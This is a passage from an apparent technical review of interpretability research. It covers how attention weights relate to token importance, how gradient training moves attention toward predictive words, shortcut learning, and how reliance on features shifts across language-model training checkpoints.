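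GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention they receive is mostly a by-product.

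The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The LLaMA results rest on two runs each. Raising attention to the same tokens in every head also strengthens both useful and useless connections, so changing only a few important heads might have had an effect that this design could not detect.

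In another experiment, the models had to pick out a name from earlier in the text, ahead of three distractors. Dangal and Shakya say that the decline of attention with distance does not predict success at this, but at 80 tokens their own figures line up:

| Model | Fall in average attention from distance 5 to 80 (%) | Correct name ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7 | 58.5 |
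| GPT-2 | 91.8 | 10.0 |

Among the three models, those whose attention fell less did better, but the models also differ in size and design, so this comparison cannot show that attention was the cause. The results within each model are better support for the authors' view. As the distance increased from 10 to 80, OPT's success rose from 36 to 84 per cent while its average attention fell sharply, although the spacing of the distractors also changed.

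### Which correction repairs which cause

The available corrections each deal with part of the problem:

| Correction | What it accounts for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weighted value vector | Short value vectors, including those of most sinks | Direction, mixing in earlier layers, later layers |
| Effective attention | Weights that cancel out within a head | Mixing, later layers; it changes nothing for short texts |
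| Rollout | Mixing across layers, and the residual path if its share is known | Value vectors, feed-forward layers |
| Head ablation | Value vectors, the residual path, all later layers | Which word the head responded to, and duplicate heads |

Some of them work together. Modarressi and colleagues, for instance, combined vector lengths with rollout, which covers both short value vectors and mixing.

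Unlike the other methods, head ablation reruns the whole network after the change. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most made little difference. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. But removing one head at a time can understate the effect of heads that duplicate each other, just as deleting one word at a time can with duplicate words. A faster approach trains an on-off switch for every head, with a penalty for leaving it on, but the result depends on the size of the penalty.

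Even when researchers know that a head matters, they may not know which words it relies on. They can narrow this down by blocking the head's attention to one position, as Sharma and colleagues did with brackets, and checking whether the prediction changes. That position still represents its own word in the first layer, but in later layers it holds a mixture of information from several words, so only changing the text itself will show whether the prediction depended on that word.

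## Why attention moves toward predictive words during training

Vector lengths, rollout and ablation all describe a network at one moment. Knowing why training raises some attention weights and lowers others also helps in interpreting a change in attention between two checkpoints. A short calculation shows why this happens in the one-layer classifier, and researchers have proved similar results for some small transformers.

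### The gradient in a one-layer classifier

Let γ_l be the word evidence at position l, meaning the score in favour of the correct label that the classifier would give if all its attention were on that position. It equals W·h_l for a positive review and −W·h_l for a negative one. The score for the correct label is then

s = Σ α_l γ_l

and the classifier gives that label a probability of σ(s). The usual loss is L = −ln σ(s), which has a slope of −(1 − σ(s)) with respect to s. A slight rise in the attention score a_l raises α_l and lowers every other weight in proportion to its size, so s changes at a rate of α_l(γ_l − s). Multiplying the two slopes and reversing the sign, because gradient descent goes downhill, gives the change in each attention score for a step of size 1:

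−∂L/∂a_l = (1 − σ(s)) · α_l · (γ_l − s)

Since s is the attention-weighted average of the evidence, a word's score rises if its evidence is above the current average and falls if it is below. If all the evidence is equal, no score changes, no matter how strong it is.

Suppose the words in a three-word review have evidence of 3, 0 and 0, and the attention weights are uniform. Then s = 1 and 1 − σ(s) = 0.27. The first word's score changes by 0.27 × ⅓ × 2 = +0.18, and the other two change by 0.27 × ⅓ × (−1) = −0.09 each. This step raises the first word's weight from 0.33 to 0.40.

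The size of the change in a word's score does not reliably show how strong the word's evidence is. If the first word's evidence were 9 instead of 3, the classifier would already be 95 per cent sure of the right answer, so the word's score would rise by only 0.095. If its evidence were 3 but its weight started at 0.01, with the rest split equally among the other words, its score would rise by 0.015. A word that favours the correct label can even lose attention. If three words have equal weights and evidence of 1, 3 and 3, the first word's score falls by 0.04 because its evidence is below the average of 2.33.

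The update has the same form for softmax attention in larger networks, with the evidence for each word replaced by a measure of how much each value vector would help lower the loss. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves this and notes that the update matches a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if its reward exceeds the current average. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) conjectures that any mechanism that routes information by content behaves similarly. In a deep network, however, a value vector's usefulness depends on all the later layers, which are changing too.

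### Evidence before attention

Training changes the evidence in the same step as the attention scores. The corresponding formula is

−∂L/∂γ_l = (1 − σ(s)) · α_l

Training can change each word's evidence even when all the words have equal evidence. At the start, when the evidence is close to 0 and attention is close to uniform, the prediction error is about 0.5 and each word in a three-word review has an attention weight of about ⅓. Each word's evidence is therefore pushed towards the correct label by about 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17, while the attention scores barely change. Over many reviews, the pushes on *film* cancel out because it occurs in both praise and complaint, but those on *wonderful* add up. The attention scores start to change once the words differ in evidence.

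An idealised case gives an idea of the delay. Suppose one word of three is predictive, the evidence of the other two stays at 0, and training adjusts the attention scores and the first word's evidence γ in small steps at the same rate. If d is the first word's lead in attention score, the two formulas together give

e^d + 2d − 1 = 1.5γ²

For small values, d is about γ²/2, so attention hardly moves until the evidence is substantial:

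| Evidence of the predictive word | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its attention weight | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Real networks adjust the two at different rates, so the figures are only illustrative.

Snell and colleagues proposed an approximate account of training in two stages. While attention is still uniform, the network learns which individual words go with which outputs. It then learns to attend to the words that were predictive in the first stage. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, had earlier analysed the gradient updates using a polarity score and an attention score for each word. Snell and colleagues say that their argument is almost exactly the same as Sun and Lu's for problems with two classes.

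In the first stage, the network learns from how often each word occurs with each output. Snell and colleagues found this by analysing a model that averages the word vectors of a text. Each occurrence of *wonderful* in a 20-word positive review adds 1/20 to the word's count for "positive", and the link between the two initially grows according to how far this count exceeds the word's average count over all outputs. IBM Model 1, a 1993 method for matching words between languages, begins with the same table of counts.

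In *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and Lu (2023) reached a similar result for a self-attention classifier of unlimited width. A word's label score rises with its occurrences in positive texts and falls with its occurrences in negative ones, with each text weighted in proportion to the classifier's current error on it. Attention enters their formula only through an average that stays fixed during training, so the result covers how evidence grows but not how attention later moves.

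### Training with attention held uniform

If evidence comes first, a network should be able to learn it without learning attention. To test this, Snell and colleagues trained a network with its attention weights frozen at uniform values. They then took the word with the highest attention weight in an ordinary network and checked whether it was among the top 5 per cent of words by evidence in the network with frozen attention. In the reverse test, they trained only the attention layer, left everything else at its random starting values, and compared the resulting attention with the ordinary network's.

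The table gives the percentage of texts in which the ordinary network's most-attended word was in the top 5 per cent by each measure:

| Dataset | Evidence learned under uniform attention | Evidence in the ordinary network | Attention learned with random evidence | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 | 63 | 19 | 5 |
| IMDB | 53 | 60 | 9 | 5 |
| Amazon reviews | 52 | 62 | 15 | 6 |
| AG News | 39 | 48 | 17 | 6 |
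| SST | 20 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Yelp reviews | 18 | 35 | 8 | 6 |

On every dataset, evidence learned without attention predicted the ordinary network's attention better than attention learned without evidence did. This supports the proposed order. It may also help explain why attention weights often agree somewhat with gradients, since the evidence learned under uniform attention also agreed with gradients.

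On SST and Yelp, however, the agreement was low. Even by the ordinary network's own evidence, the most-attended word ranked in the top 5 per cent in only a quarter of SST sentences. Some of the disagreement comes from variation between training runs. When Snell and colleagues retrained the SST classifier from different starting values, agreement between the two runs' attention did not exceed 20 per cent until the new run's accuracy had reached 78 per cent (its final accuracy was 84 per cent). The figures for frozen attention are also the highest reached during training, because the agreement rose and then fell.

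A copying task tests the theory by making the counts useless. Snell and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention to take a list of words and output the same list. Each list was a different ordering of the same 40 words, so every input word occurred equally often with every output word. In 20 runs, the network sometimes failed to learn the task, and it learned more slowly overall than when the 40 words were drawn from a vocabulary of 60, where every run succeeded. The theory had predicted this difficulty, but one of the researchers had expected the network to learn such a simple task every time.

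Whether a run failed depended on its starting values. A network with eight attention heads was likely to learn the task if at least one head had starting values that would have worked in a single-head network, and likely to fail otherwise. One head was enough to perform the task, so the extra heads helped only by giving training more chances to find the solution.

### Where attention does not follow the evidence

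Snell and colleagues also give examples in which their account fails. With more than two possible answers, the best attention can be on words that are misleading individually. Suppose that three words contribute these scores and that answer A is correct:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word 2 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Word 3 | 0 | 5 | −10 |

The probability of A is 33 per cent with all the attention on word 1, and less than 1 per cent with all of it on word 2 or word 3. Splitting the attention evenly between words 2 and 3 gives A a probability of 86 per cent, with scores of 0, −2.5 and −2.5, because each word rules out the answer that the other supports. The best weights are therefore 0, ½ and ½, even though word 1 has the most evidence by itself. Snell and colleagues consider such cases rare in real data. In a translation model where they could calculate the best attention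 exactly, 53 per cent of the time the position with the most weight was among the top 5 per cent by evidence.

Evidence can also move away from the word it came from. In another experiment, a text of 40 numbers was positive if it contained the number 1, and the network again had uniform attention. Early in training, the evidence was highest at the position of the 1. After long training, it was highest at the last position and only about average at the 1. The LSTM had carried the information along the text, which may be why the agreement with ordinary attention fell late in training.

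Finally, the formula treats each attention score as a number that training can set freely, but a network computes its scores with parameters shared across all texts. Snell and colleagues changed the copying task so that the network had to output the words in a fixed scrambled order. Words provide the same evidence in both tasks, and the vocabulary was again 60 words. The network learned plain copying within 300 steps every time but always failed at the scrambled version. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to the LSTM's tendency to move its attention through a text in order.

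### Proofs about the selected words

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied a classifier that computes its attention scores directly from the word vectors. The score of word w is p·E_w, where E_w is the word's vector and p is a learned attention vector, and the evidence comes from the product of E_w with a fixed output vector v. They define a word's signed frequency as

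f_w = (occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (total words in the dataset)

If *wonderful* occurs 300 times in positive reviews and 20 times in negative ones, in a collection of 1,000 reviews of 100 words, its signed frequency is 280/100,000 = 0.0028. Wu and colleagues prove that one gradient step of size η from random starting values gives approximately

E_w(new) = E_w(old) + (η/2) · f_w · v

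The first training step moves each word's vector along v according to the word's signed frequency. The attention vector p changes only by a small error term, so the network starts to learn what words indicate before it learns where to attend.

They then froze the word vectors and analysed the training of p alone. They assumed that every text contains exactly one word that occurs only in texts with the same label, while all its other words occur equally often with both labels. Under this assumption, p grows without limit. If its direction settles, the predictive word in each text ends up with the highest attention score, although irrelevant words may tie with it unless further conditions hold.

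The proof covers networks very different from real ones. For 1,000 reviews of 100 words each, its conditions require a first step of size 40 billion or more and word vectors with more than 10^185 entries. The result may also hold under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a network with a few hundred entries per vector.

Experiments on IMDB and Yelp reviews give better support for the predicted outcome. Wu and colleagues removed function words, punctuation and rare words from the reviews, then trained all the parameters together until the networks converged. A word's evidence tracked the difference between its frequencies in positive and negative reviews, and its attention score tracked the size of that difference, regardless of sign. A two-layer network showed much the same pattern. However, these results are for fully trained networks, so they do not show the order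 in which evidence and attention developed.

Signed frequency also doesn't capture anything that depends on combinations of words, such as negation. If *not good* and *not bad* are equally common, *not* counts as irrelevant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the frequencies of single words.

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, had earlier asked where attention ends up if the evidence stays fixed and training adjusts only p. Their results apply to general data. In each text, the attention eventually concentrates on a selected token, and the direction of p is that of the solution to this problem:

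minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_selected − k_t) ≥ 1 for every other token t in every text

where k is a token's key. In other words, the shortest vector that separates the selected tokens from all others by a fixed gap gives the direction. Because p keeps growing along it, the weights of the selected tokens approach 1. Attention on a word can therefore keep rising late in training when the network is learning nothing new about the word.

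Attention does not always select the token with the most evidence. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such tokens only under restrictive conditions, such as a single training text in which all the other tokens have equal evidence. In general, it may settle on tokens that merely have more evidence than their closest competitors.

The factor α_l in the gradient formula helps explain why starting values matter. Suppose three words have evidence of 3, 2 and −5 and start with weights of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39. The average evidence, weighted by attention, is −0.72, so the first two words both gain attention, but the second word's score rises 44 times as fast as the first's. The first word would eventually overtake the second if each score could change independently, but it may never do so when the scores depend on shared parameters.

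Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* that a one-layer transformer learns which words are evidence for the answer before its attention shifts toward them, when its attention matrices and hidden output layer all train at the same time. The task was to decide whether a text contained both target words. Every text also included one common word, as English texts include *the*. In the first phase, the output layer learned positive scores for the two target words and a negative score for the common word. By the end of this phase, the network classified every training text correctly, but its attention had barely changed. In the second phase, the target words' attention scores for each other rose, their scores for the common word fell, and the loss dropped almost to zero.

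In this model, the rise in attention makes the network more confident in answers that were already correct. Anyone judging by the attention curves would therefore conclude that the network learned the two words later than it did. The proof assumes unrelated word vectors and filler words that each occur only once in the training data, but the delay has the same cause as in the simple classifier, where attention cannot respond to a difference in evidence until that difference exists.

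### Attention and the word vectors

Attention to a word also affects what the network later learns about it. The push on a word's evidence is (1 − σ(s))·α_l, so the evidence changes slowly when the word gets little attention. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) derived a corresponding result for the word vectors of a self-attention model and tested it on texts with one informative number among many irrelevant ones. The answer depended on whether the informative number was odd or even. Attention to the irrelevant numbers soon fell almost to zero, and their vectors then nearly stopped changing, while those of the informative numbers continued to grow. A word's vector is therefore likely to change faster when attention to the word rises, so comparing attention weights between checkpoints is least reliable for words whose attention has risen.

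Their main result is that word vectors reflect simple statistics before complicated ones. If training begins from small values, the vectors first reflect which label each word goes with, and later which label it goes with when particular other words are present. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, the similarities between the vectors of the 200 most frequent tokens quickly came to match the similarities between the tokens that tend to follow them. The match then weakened and levelled off as the vectors took in more of the context.

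When the simple statistics are useless, learning can be slow, as in the copying task. Yao and colleagues trained a network without attention on sums such as (x₁ + x₂) mod M, the remainder when the sum is divided by M, with numbers from 1 to 20. If M divides 20, each number occurs equally often with every answer, and learning slowed sharply for exactly those values of M. The gradient formula suggests that in a network with attention, attention would stay flat for a long part of training on such a task, even though the words are essential to the answer.

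### Frequent tokens first

Common tokens may be the first to gain attention in a language model. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer trained from very small initial parameters to predict the next token. In their artificial data, the next token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random, with some tokens more common than others. Only the current token therefore helps predict the next one.

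The analysis divides training into four stages:

1. The token vectors and the output layer line up along a single direction, which depends on the token frequencies. The attention parameters hardly change, because their gradient is zero at the starting point.
2. The attention parameters grow exponentially, and all tokens begin to attend to the most frequent one (focus).
3. The vectors of the most frequent token and of the others change in opposite directions, which weakens the other tokens' attention to it (dilution).
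4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open up a new direction for the vectors, and the cycle begins again with the next most frequent token.

Focus arises because all the token vectors lie along one line. The attention score of token j for token i is then proportional to π_i·π_j, where π is a token's frequency, so the scores rank tokens in the same order for every i, with the most frequent first. This is useful for the most frequent token, since attending to occurrences of the same token helps predict a repeat. As a side effect, rare tokens also attend most to the most frequent token, even though it doesn't help predict what comes next.

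Chen and colleagues observed the cycle in a network trained on four tokens with frequencies of 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most frequent token rose from every position. After that, the most frequent token still attended to itself, but the other tokens attended to it less, and the vectors of the rarer tokens became shorter.

They also trained the same kind of model on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and TinyStories (simple children's stories). During training, the attention of the word *continue* in one WikiText input first spread out, then concentrated on a very common whitespace token, spread out again and finally settled on *continue* itself. TinyStories gave similar results. These models have only one layer, and the analysis leaves out the multiple heads, interactions between layers and normalisation steps of ordinary transformers, so it can't explain,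 for instance, how some heads come to follow grammatical relations.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention goes to predictive words rather than irrelevant ones, however common the irrelevant ones are. The difference is partly due to the task. The word *the* doesn't help a sentiment classifier because it occurs equally in praise and complaint, but a language model has to predict *the* constantly and can lower its loss a good deal by learning the common tokens first. An early rise in attention to a common word is therefore weaker evidence of usefulness in a language model than in a classifier.

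The dilution stage also shows that attention to a token can fall without the token becoming less useful. The most frequent token was no more informative to the rarer tokens during the focus stage than afterwards. According to the analysis, the attention parameters keep essentially the same direction during dilution, and attention falls because of changes in the token vectors the network uses to compute queries and keys. In a one-layer model, a researcher can check this by recomputing the attention weights with the later checkpoint's attention parameters and the earlier checkpoint's token vectors. If attention returns to its earlier level, the change in the vectors caused the fall.

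## How reliance on features changes during training

Small attention models tend to learn what a word indicates before their attention moves towards it. Similarly, the vectors in larger text models can carry information about a feature long before the models' predictions depend on it. To find when reliance changes, researchers therefore need to measure at each checkpoint both whether the feature is present and how removing it affects predictions.

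### A neuron that detects German

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) reports both measurements on a small Pythia model. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published many checkpoints. The paper studies neurons, which are single numbers that a transformer's feed-forward layers compute at each position. One neuron in layer 3 is active mainly on German text.

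To measure how well the neuron detects German, the researchers recorded its value 10,000 times on German text and 10,000 times on English text. They fitted a threshold to 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. The F1 score was 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. To measure how much the model uses the neuron, they fixed the neuron at its average value on English text and recorded how much the model's loss on German text rose. The loss rose by 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20 and by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100.

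The design separates having a feature from using it because the first measurement depends only on the neuron's own value, while the second depends on what later layers do with that value. Fixing the neuron at its English average instead of at zero removes only the signal that the text is German.

The shrinking loss is unlikely to explain this growth in the relative effect. The loss would have had to fall to one twenty-fifth of its value to raise the effect from 0.4 to 10 per cent, and most of its fall came around checkpoint 10.

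Quirke and colleagues traced part of the growing effect to 189 German trigrams (sequences of three tokens). Neurons in later layers recognise the start of a trigram and raise the probability of the token that completes it. In the finished model, they do this only if the German neuron is active. By about checkpoint 10, the model had learned to predict nearly all the trigrams, and removing the German neuron barely affected these predictions. By the end of training, removing it more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. The researchers picked trigrams for which the neuron matters, so this figure does not apply to German text in general.

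The model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved while their dependence on the German neuron grew, so a loss curve would not have revealed this growing dependence, and neither would a curve of the neuron's F1 score. Quirke and colleagues do not know why it happened, but they suspect that requiring the German neuron to be active stops the trigram neurons from responding by mistake to unrelated text.

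The effect at checkpoint 20 could also be small because other neurons detected German too. At some point in training, 229 neurons did so with an F1 score of at least 0.85. But most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and removing them one at a time rarely had a noticeable effect at any checkpoint. Information spread thinly over many neurons might still have served as a backup. Placing the same trigrams after English words would test whether the model relies on the language of the text, rather than on a single neuron.

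The timing of the first stage may also be specific to Pythia. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising to its full value early in training. Quirke and colleagues think this could partly explain why so many abilities appeared together around checkpoint 10.

### Grammar against surface cues

More pretraining can also change which of two features a model prefers to learn from. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents MSGS, a collection of 20 conflict tests that pair each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. In one test, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in *-ing* and contains the word *the*, while the negative sentences have neither property. The negative sentences still have *-ing* verbs in subordinate clauses, so a model has to work out the sentence's structure to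 use the linguistic feature.

The score is the correlation between the linguistic feature and the model's predictions on test sentences where the two features disagree. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it favours neither. Nine control tasks each check whether a model can learn a single feature when no other feature competes with it.

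Warstadt and colleagues used RoBERTa, a transformer of the same type as BERT. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa model, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion. Nearly all the models did well on the controls, but those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic features, one of which was whether a sentence contains an adjective. But when a linguistic feature competed with a surface feature, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface one.

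Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones in which the features disagreed and the label followed grammar. The number of such sentences needed to change a model's preference gives a finer measure of its strength:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of disagreeing sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
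| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% |

In the task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, the public model needed 10 disagreeing sentences among 10,000, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

These results compare separately trained models, not checkpoints of one run, and the models differed in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues chose the network size separately for each amount of text, and the public model's data included news and web pages that theirs lacked. Like other conflict tests, MSGS also does not show what the models relied on before fine-tuning. It is safe to conclude that these models could learn to use most of the grammatical features well before they preferred them, but the table does not show when the preference would change in a single training run.

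Later work supports the findings for small amounts of pretraining data. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to pretrain language models on at most 100 million words, used MSGS as a hidden test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) repeats the estimate that models like RoBERTa need over a billion words before they favour grammar overall. *Mini Minds* (2023) describes two small models built for the competition, which scored above 0.9 on nearly all the control tasks and lower when features competed. This fits the original finding that models can learn a feature without preferring it, but models this small cannot confirm the shift that Warstadt and colleagues found between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

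### Why networks learn the easier feature first

Theoretical work on shortcuts helps explain why a network might use an easy feature for a long time when a better one is available. Most of this work studies artificial data or images, so it suggests mechanisms that might operate in text models but doesn't show that they do.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In a typical experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always equalled the label. The shortcut was the product of four other entries and equalled the label in a fraction λ of the examples. A product of more entries is harder to learn because no smaller group of those entries helps predict it. In strings of n entries, each entry added to the product shrinks the initial gradient towards the feature by a factor of roughly √n. The network therefore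 begins learning a much simpler shortcut well before the core feature, provided that the shortcut agrees with the label often enough.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature also receives weaker gradients. The best score that the shortcut alone can give is ln(λ/(1 − λ)) in favour of the label it indicates. The network then gives the correct label a probability of λ when the shortcut is right and 1 − λ when it is wrong. Its average prediction error, the factor 1 − σ(s) that also scales the updates to attention, is

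λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Before training, the average error was ½. The push towards the core feature is therefore 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut:

| Share of examples in which the shortcut is right (λ) | Remaining push towards the core feature |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 96% |
| 0.90 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 4% |

The experiments showed a similar pattern. The time to learn the core feature barely changed as λ increased to a threshold, then rose steeply. With unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when λ was 0.99, but they performed worse with limited data. Shortcuts nearly as complex as the core feature also slowed learning.

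Networks sometimes learn parts of the shortcut and parts of the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which learning each term helps with the next. Some methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts stop training early and assume that the shortcut fails in the examples the network gets wrong. These methods worked on the simple products, but on the staircase data they were poor at identifying examples in which the shortcut fails.

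How fast a shortcut gains influence depends on its predictivity and its availability. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved this for wide two-layer networks early in training. If the two classes are equally common, the contribution of a shortcut that is right in a share λ of examples grows in proportion to (2λ − 1)·‖v_s‖², where v_s is the vector that represents it in the input. The contribution of a core feature that is always right, with vector v_c, grows in proportion to ‖v_c‖². A shortcut that is right 95 per cent of the time therefore contributes more than the core feature if its vector is just over 5 per cent longer. They also trained a small image network on handwritten digits whose colours mostly matched their labels. For the first two passes through the data, the network's output depended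 almost entirely on colour.

### Shortcuts that dominate or recede

Two 2026 papers examine when a model's reliance on the core feature catches up with its reliance on a spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the core feature), so neither entry is informative on its own. The third entry is a shortcut that usually agrees with the label.

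In the early steps, both features grow at similar percentage rates, but the shortcut receives an additional push about √d times as large. The network soon classifies most examples confidently by the shortcut alone. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, so the network learns little about the first two entries. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut is right and 0 per cent where it is wrong, even after about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature without a shortcut.

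The theorem covers only extreme correlations, in which the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. For a fixed share, the evidence comes from simulations and an idealised analysis of one neuron. In the simulations, the core feature could overtake the shortcut if enough examples contradicted the shortcut. In the analysis, the core feature grows at a rate of 0.40 if the shortcut fails in 10 per cent of examples and 0.09 if it fails in 1 per cent. The average error 2λ(1 − λ) is again a factor in this rate, so the core feature grows more slowly when the shortcut leaves fewer errors to correct.

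Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training examples as players in a game. Each example pushes the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and whichever strategy reduces the loss more spreads among the examples. In their theory, gradient descent on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while random small batches favour the core feature because their randomness can move the network away from the shortcut strategy. Networks they trained on images of coloured digits learned colour first and shape later. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

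The game theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, so it cannot explain how those parts arise. Its result about small batches does not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, because that theorem requires very large batches, whose gradients vary little.

### Why the shortcut stays

A network can learn the core feature completely and still keep the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues give a simplified explanation. Let C be the score that the core part of the network adds for the correct label, and S the score that the shortcut part adds for the label it indicates. The average loss is

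L = −λ ln σ(C + S) − (1 − λ) ln σ(C − S)

For λ = 0.9, the value of S with the lowest loss is 2.2 when C is 0, and it falls only to 1.1 when C is 5. It stays above zero because the shortcut is still right nine times out of ten, so using it makes the network's correct answers slightly more confident on average. With C = 5 and S = 1.1, the correct label has a probability of 99.8 per cent when the shortcut is right and 98.0 per cent when it is wrong. The network answers correctly in both cases, so accuracy does not reveal that its output still depends on the shortcut.

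For λ = 0.6, the best value of S falls from 0.4 to 0.2. This fits the experiments, in which a weak shortcut faded from the network's vectors as the core feature grew. A strong shortcut remained, even with a penalty on large parameters.

In the trained networks, largely separate groups of neurons represented the core feature and the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the shortcut was right half the time, reduced the parameters attached to the shortcut neurons and improved accuracy on examples where the shortcut failed. The improvement was largest early in training. By then, the network's vectors evidently already contained useful information about the core feature, but the last layer gave more weight to the shortcut.

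LaBonte and Muthukumar also found separate groups of neurons and a lasting shortcut in their simulations. Language models may not have the same division, since Pythia's later layers came to combine the German neuron with the trigrams.

### Detectors tracked across checkpoints

Following one neuron or two planted features leaves out most of what a language model learns. To follow thousands of features at once, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They call these directions features too, but "detector" is clearer because each is active when the text has some property.

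Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each of a series of Pythia checkpoints. They started each one from the parameters of the last, so that a given detector could keep its number. To measure how far detector i had formed by step t, they took the tokens in context that activated it most at the end of training and calculated

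M_i(t) = average similarity of the model's vectors for these tokens − average similarity for random tokens

using the vectors from step t. Detectors for single tokens, such as *century*, scored highly from the start. Those for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The detectors' directions continued to shift after their meanings had settled and became stable only late in training.

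These measurements show whether the network has information about a feature, not whether it uses that information. The early score for single tokens comes largely from the transformer's design, since even an untrained network looks up the same vector for *century* every time it occurs. Such a network has not yet learned to predict anything from that vector. The score for concepts may rise partly because the researchers chose examples by how strongly they activated the feature at the end of training.

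Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, come closer to measuring use. They trained a crosscoder, which finds one shared list of detectors for several checkpoints. They then estimated how much setting a detector to zero at each checkpoint would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in *the cats sleep* over *the cats sleeps*. If IE_c is the estimated effect at checkpoint c, the detector's relative effect is

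|IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

with the sum running over the checkpoints compared. The table gives this share for some detectors in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training text:

| Property detected | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part *-ans* | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word part *man* | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
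| Nouns formed from verbs, such as *reaction* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In general, detectors for particular tokens lost influence and detectors for grammatical groups gained it. The model's accuracy at choosing verb forms had already passed 90 per cent at 4 billion tokens and stayed about the same afterwards, even as the detectors it relied on changed. The German neuron showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

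The shares do not measure the size of an effect. A detector with a share of 0.99 might matter little even at its peak, though Bayazit and colleagues limited this problem by studying the detectors with the largest effects at each checkpoint. They approximated the effects with integrated gradients, examined only the middle layer and labelled the detectors by hand. Single trajectories are also hard to interpret. In the row for *man*, the model may have stopped using the information and started again, or another detector may have carried it in between.

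In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early detectors responded to one language, and later ones more often responded to several. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the most influential detectors fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose between 55 and 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer detectors with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this is because Hindi and Arabic have more complex agreement rules.

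### Readable information and steering

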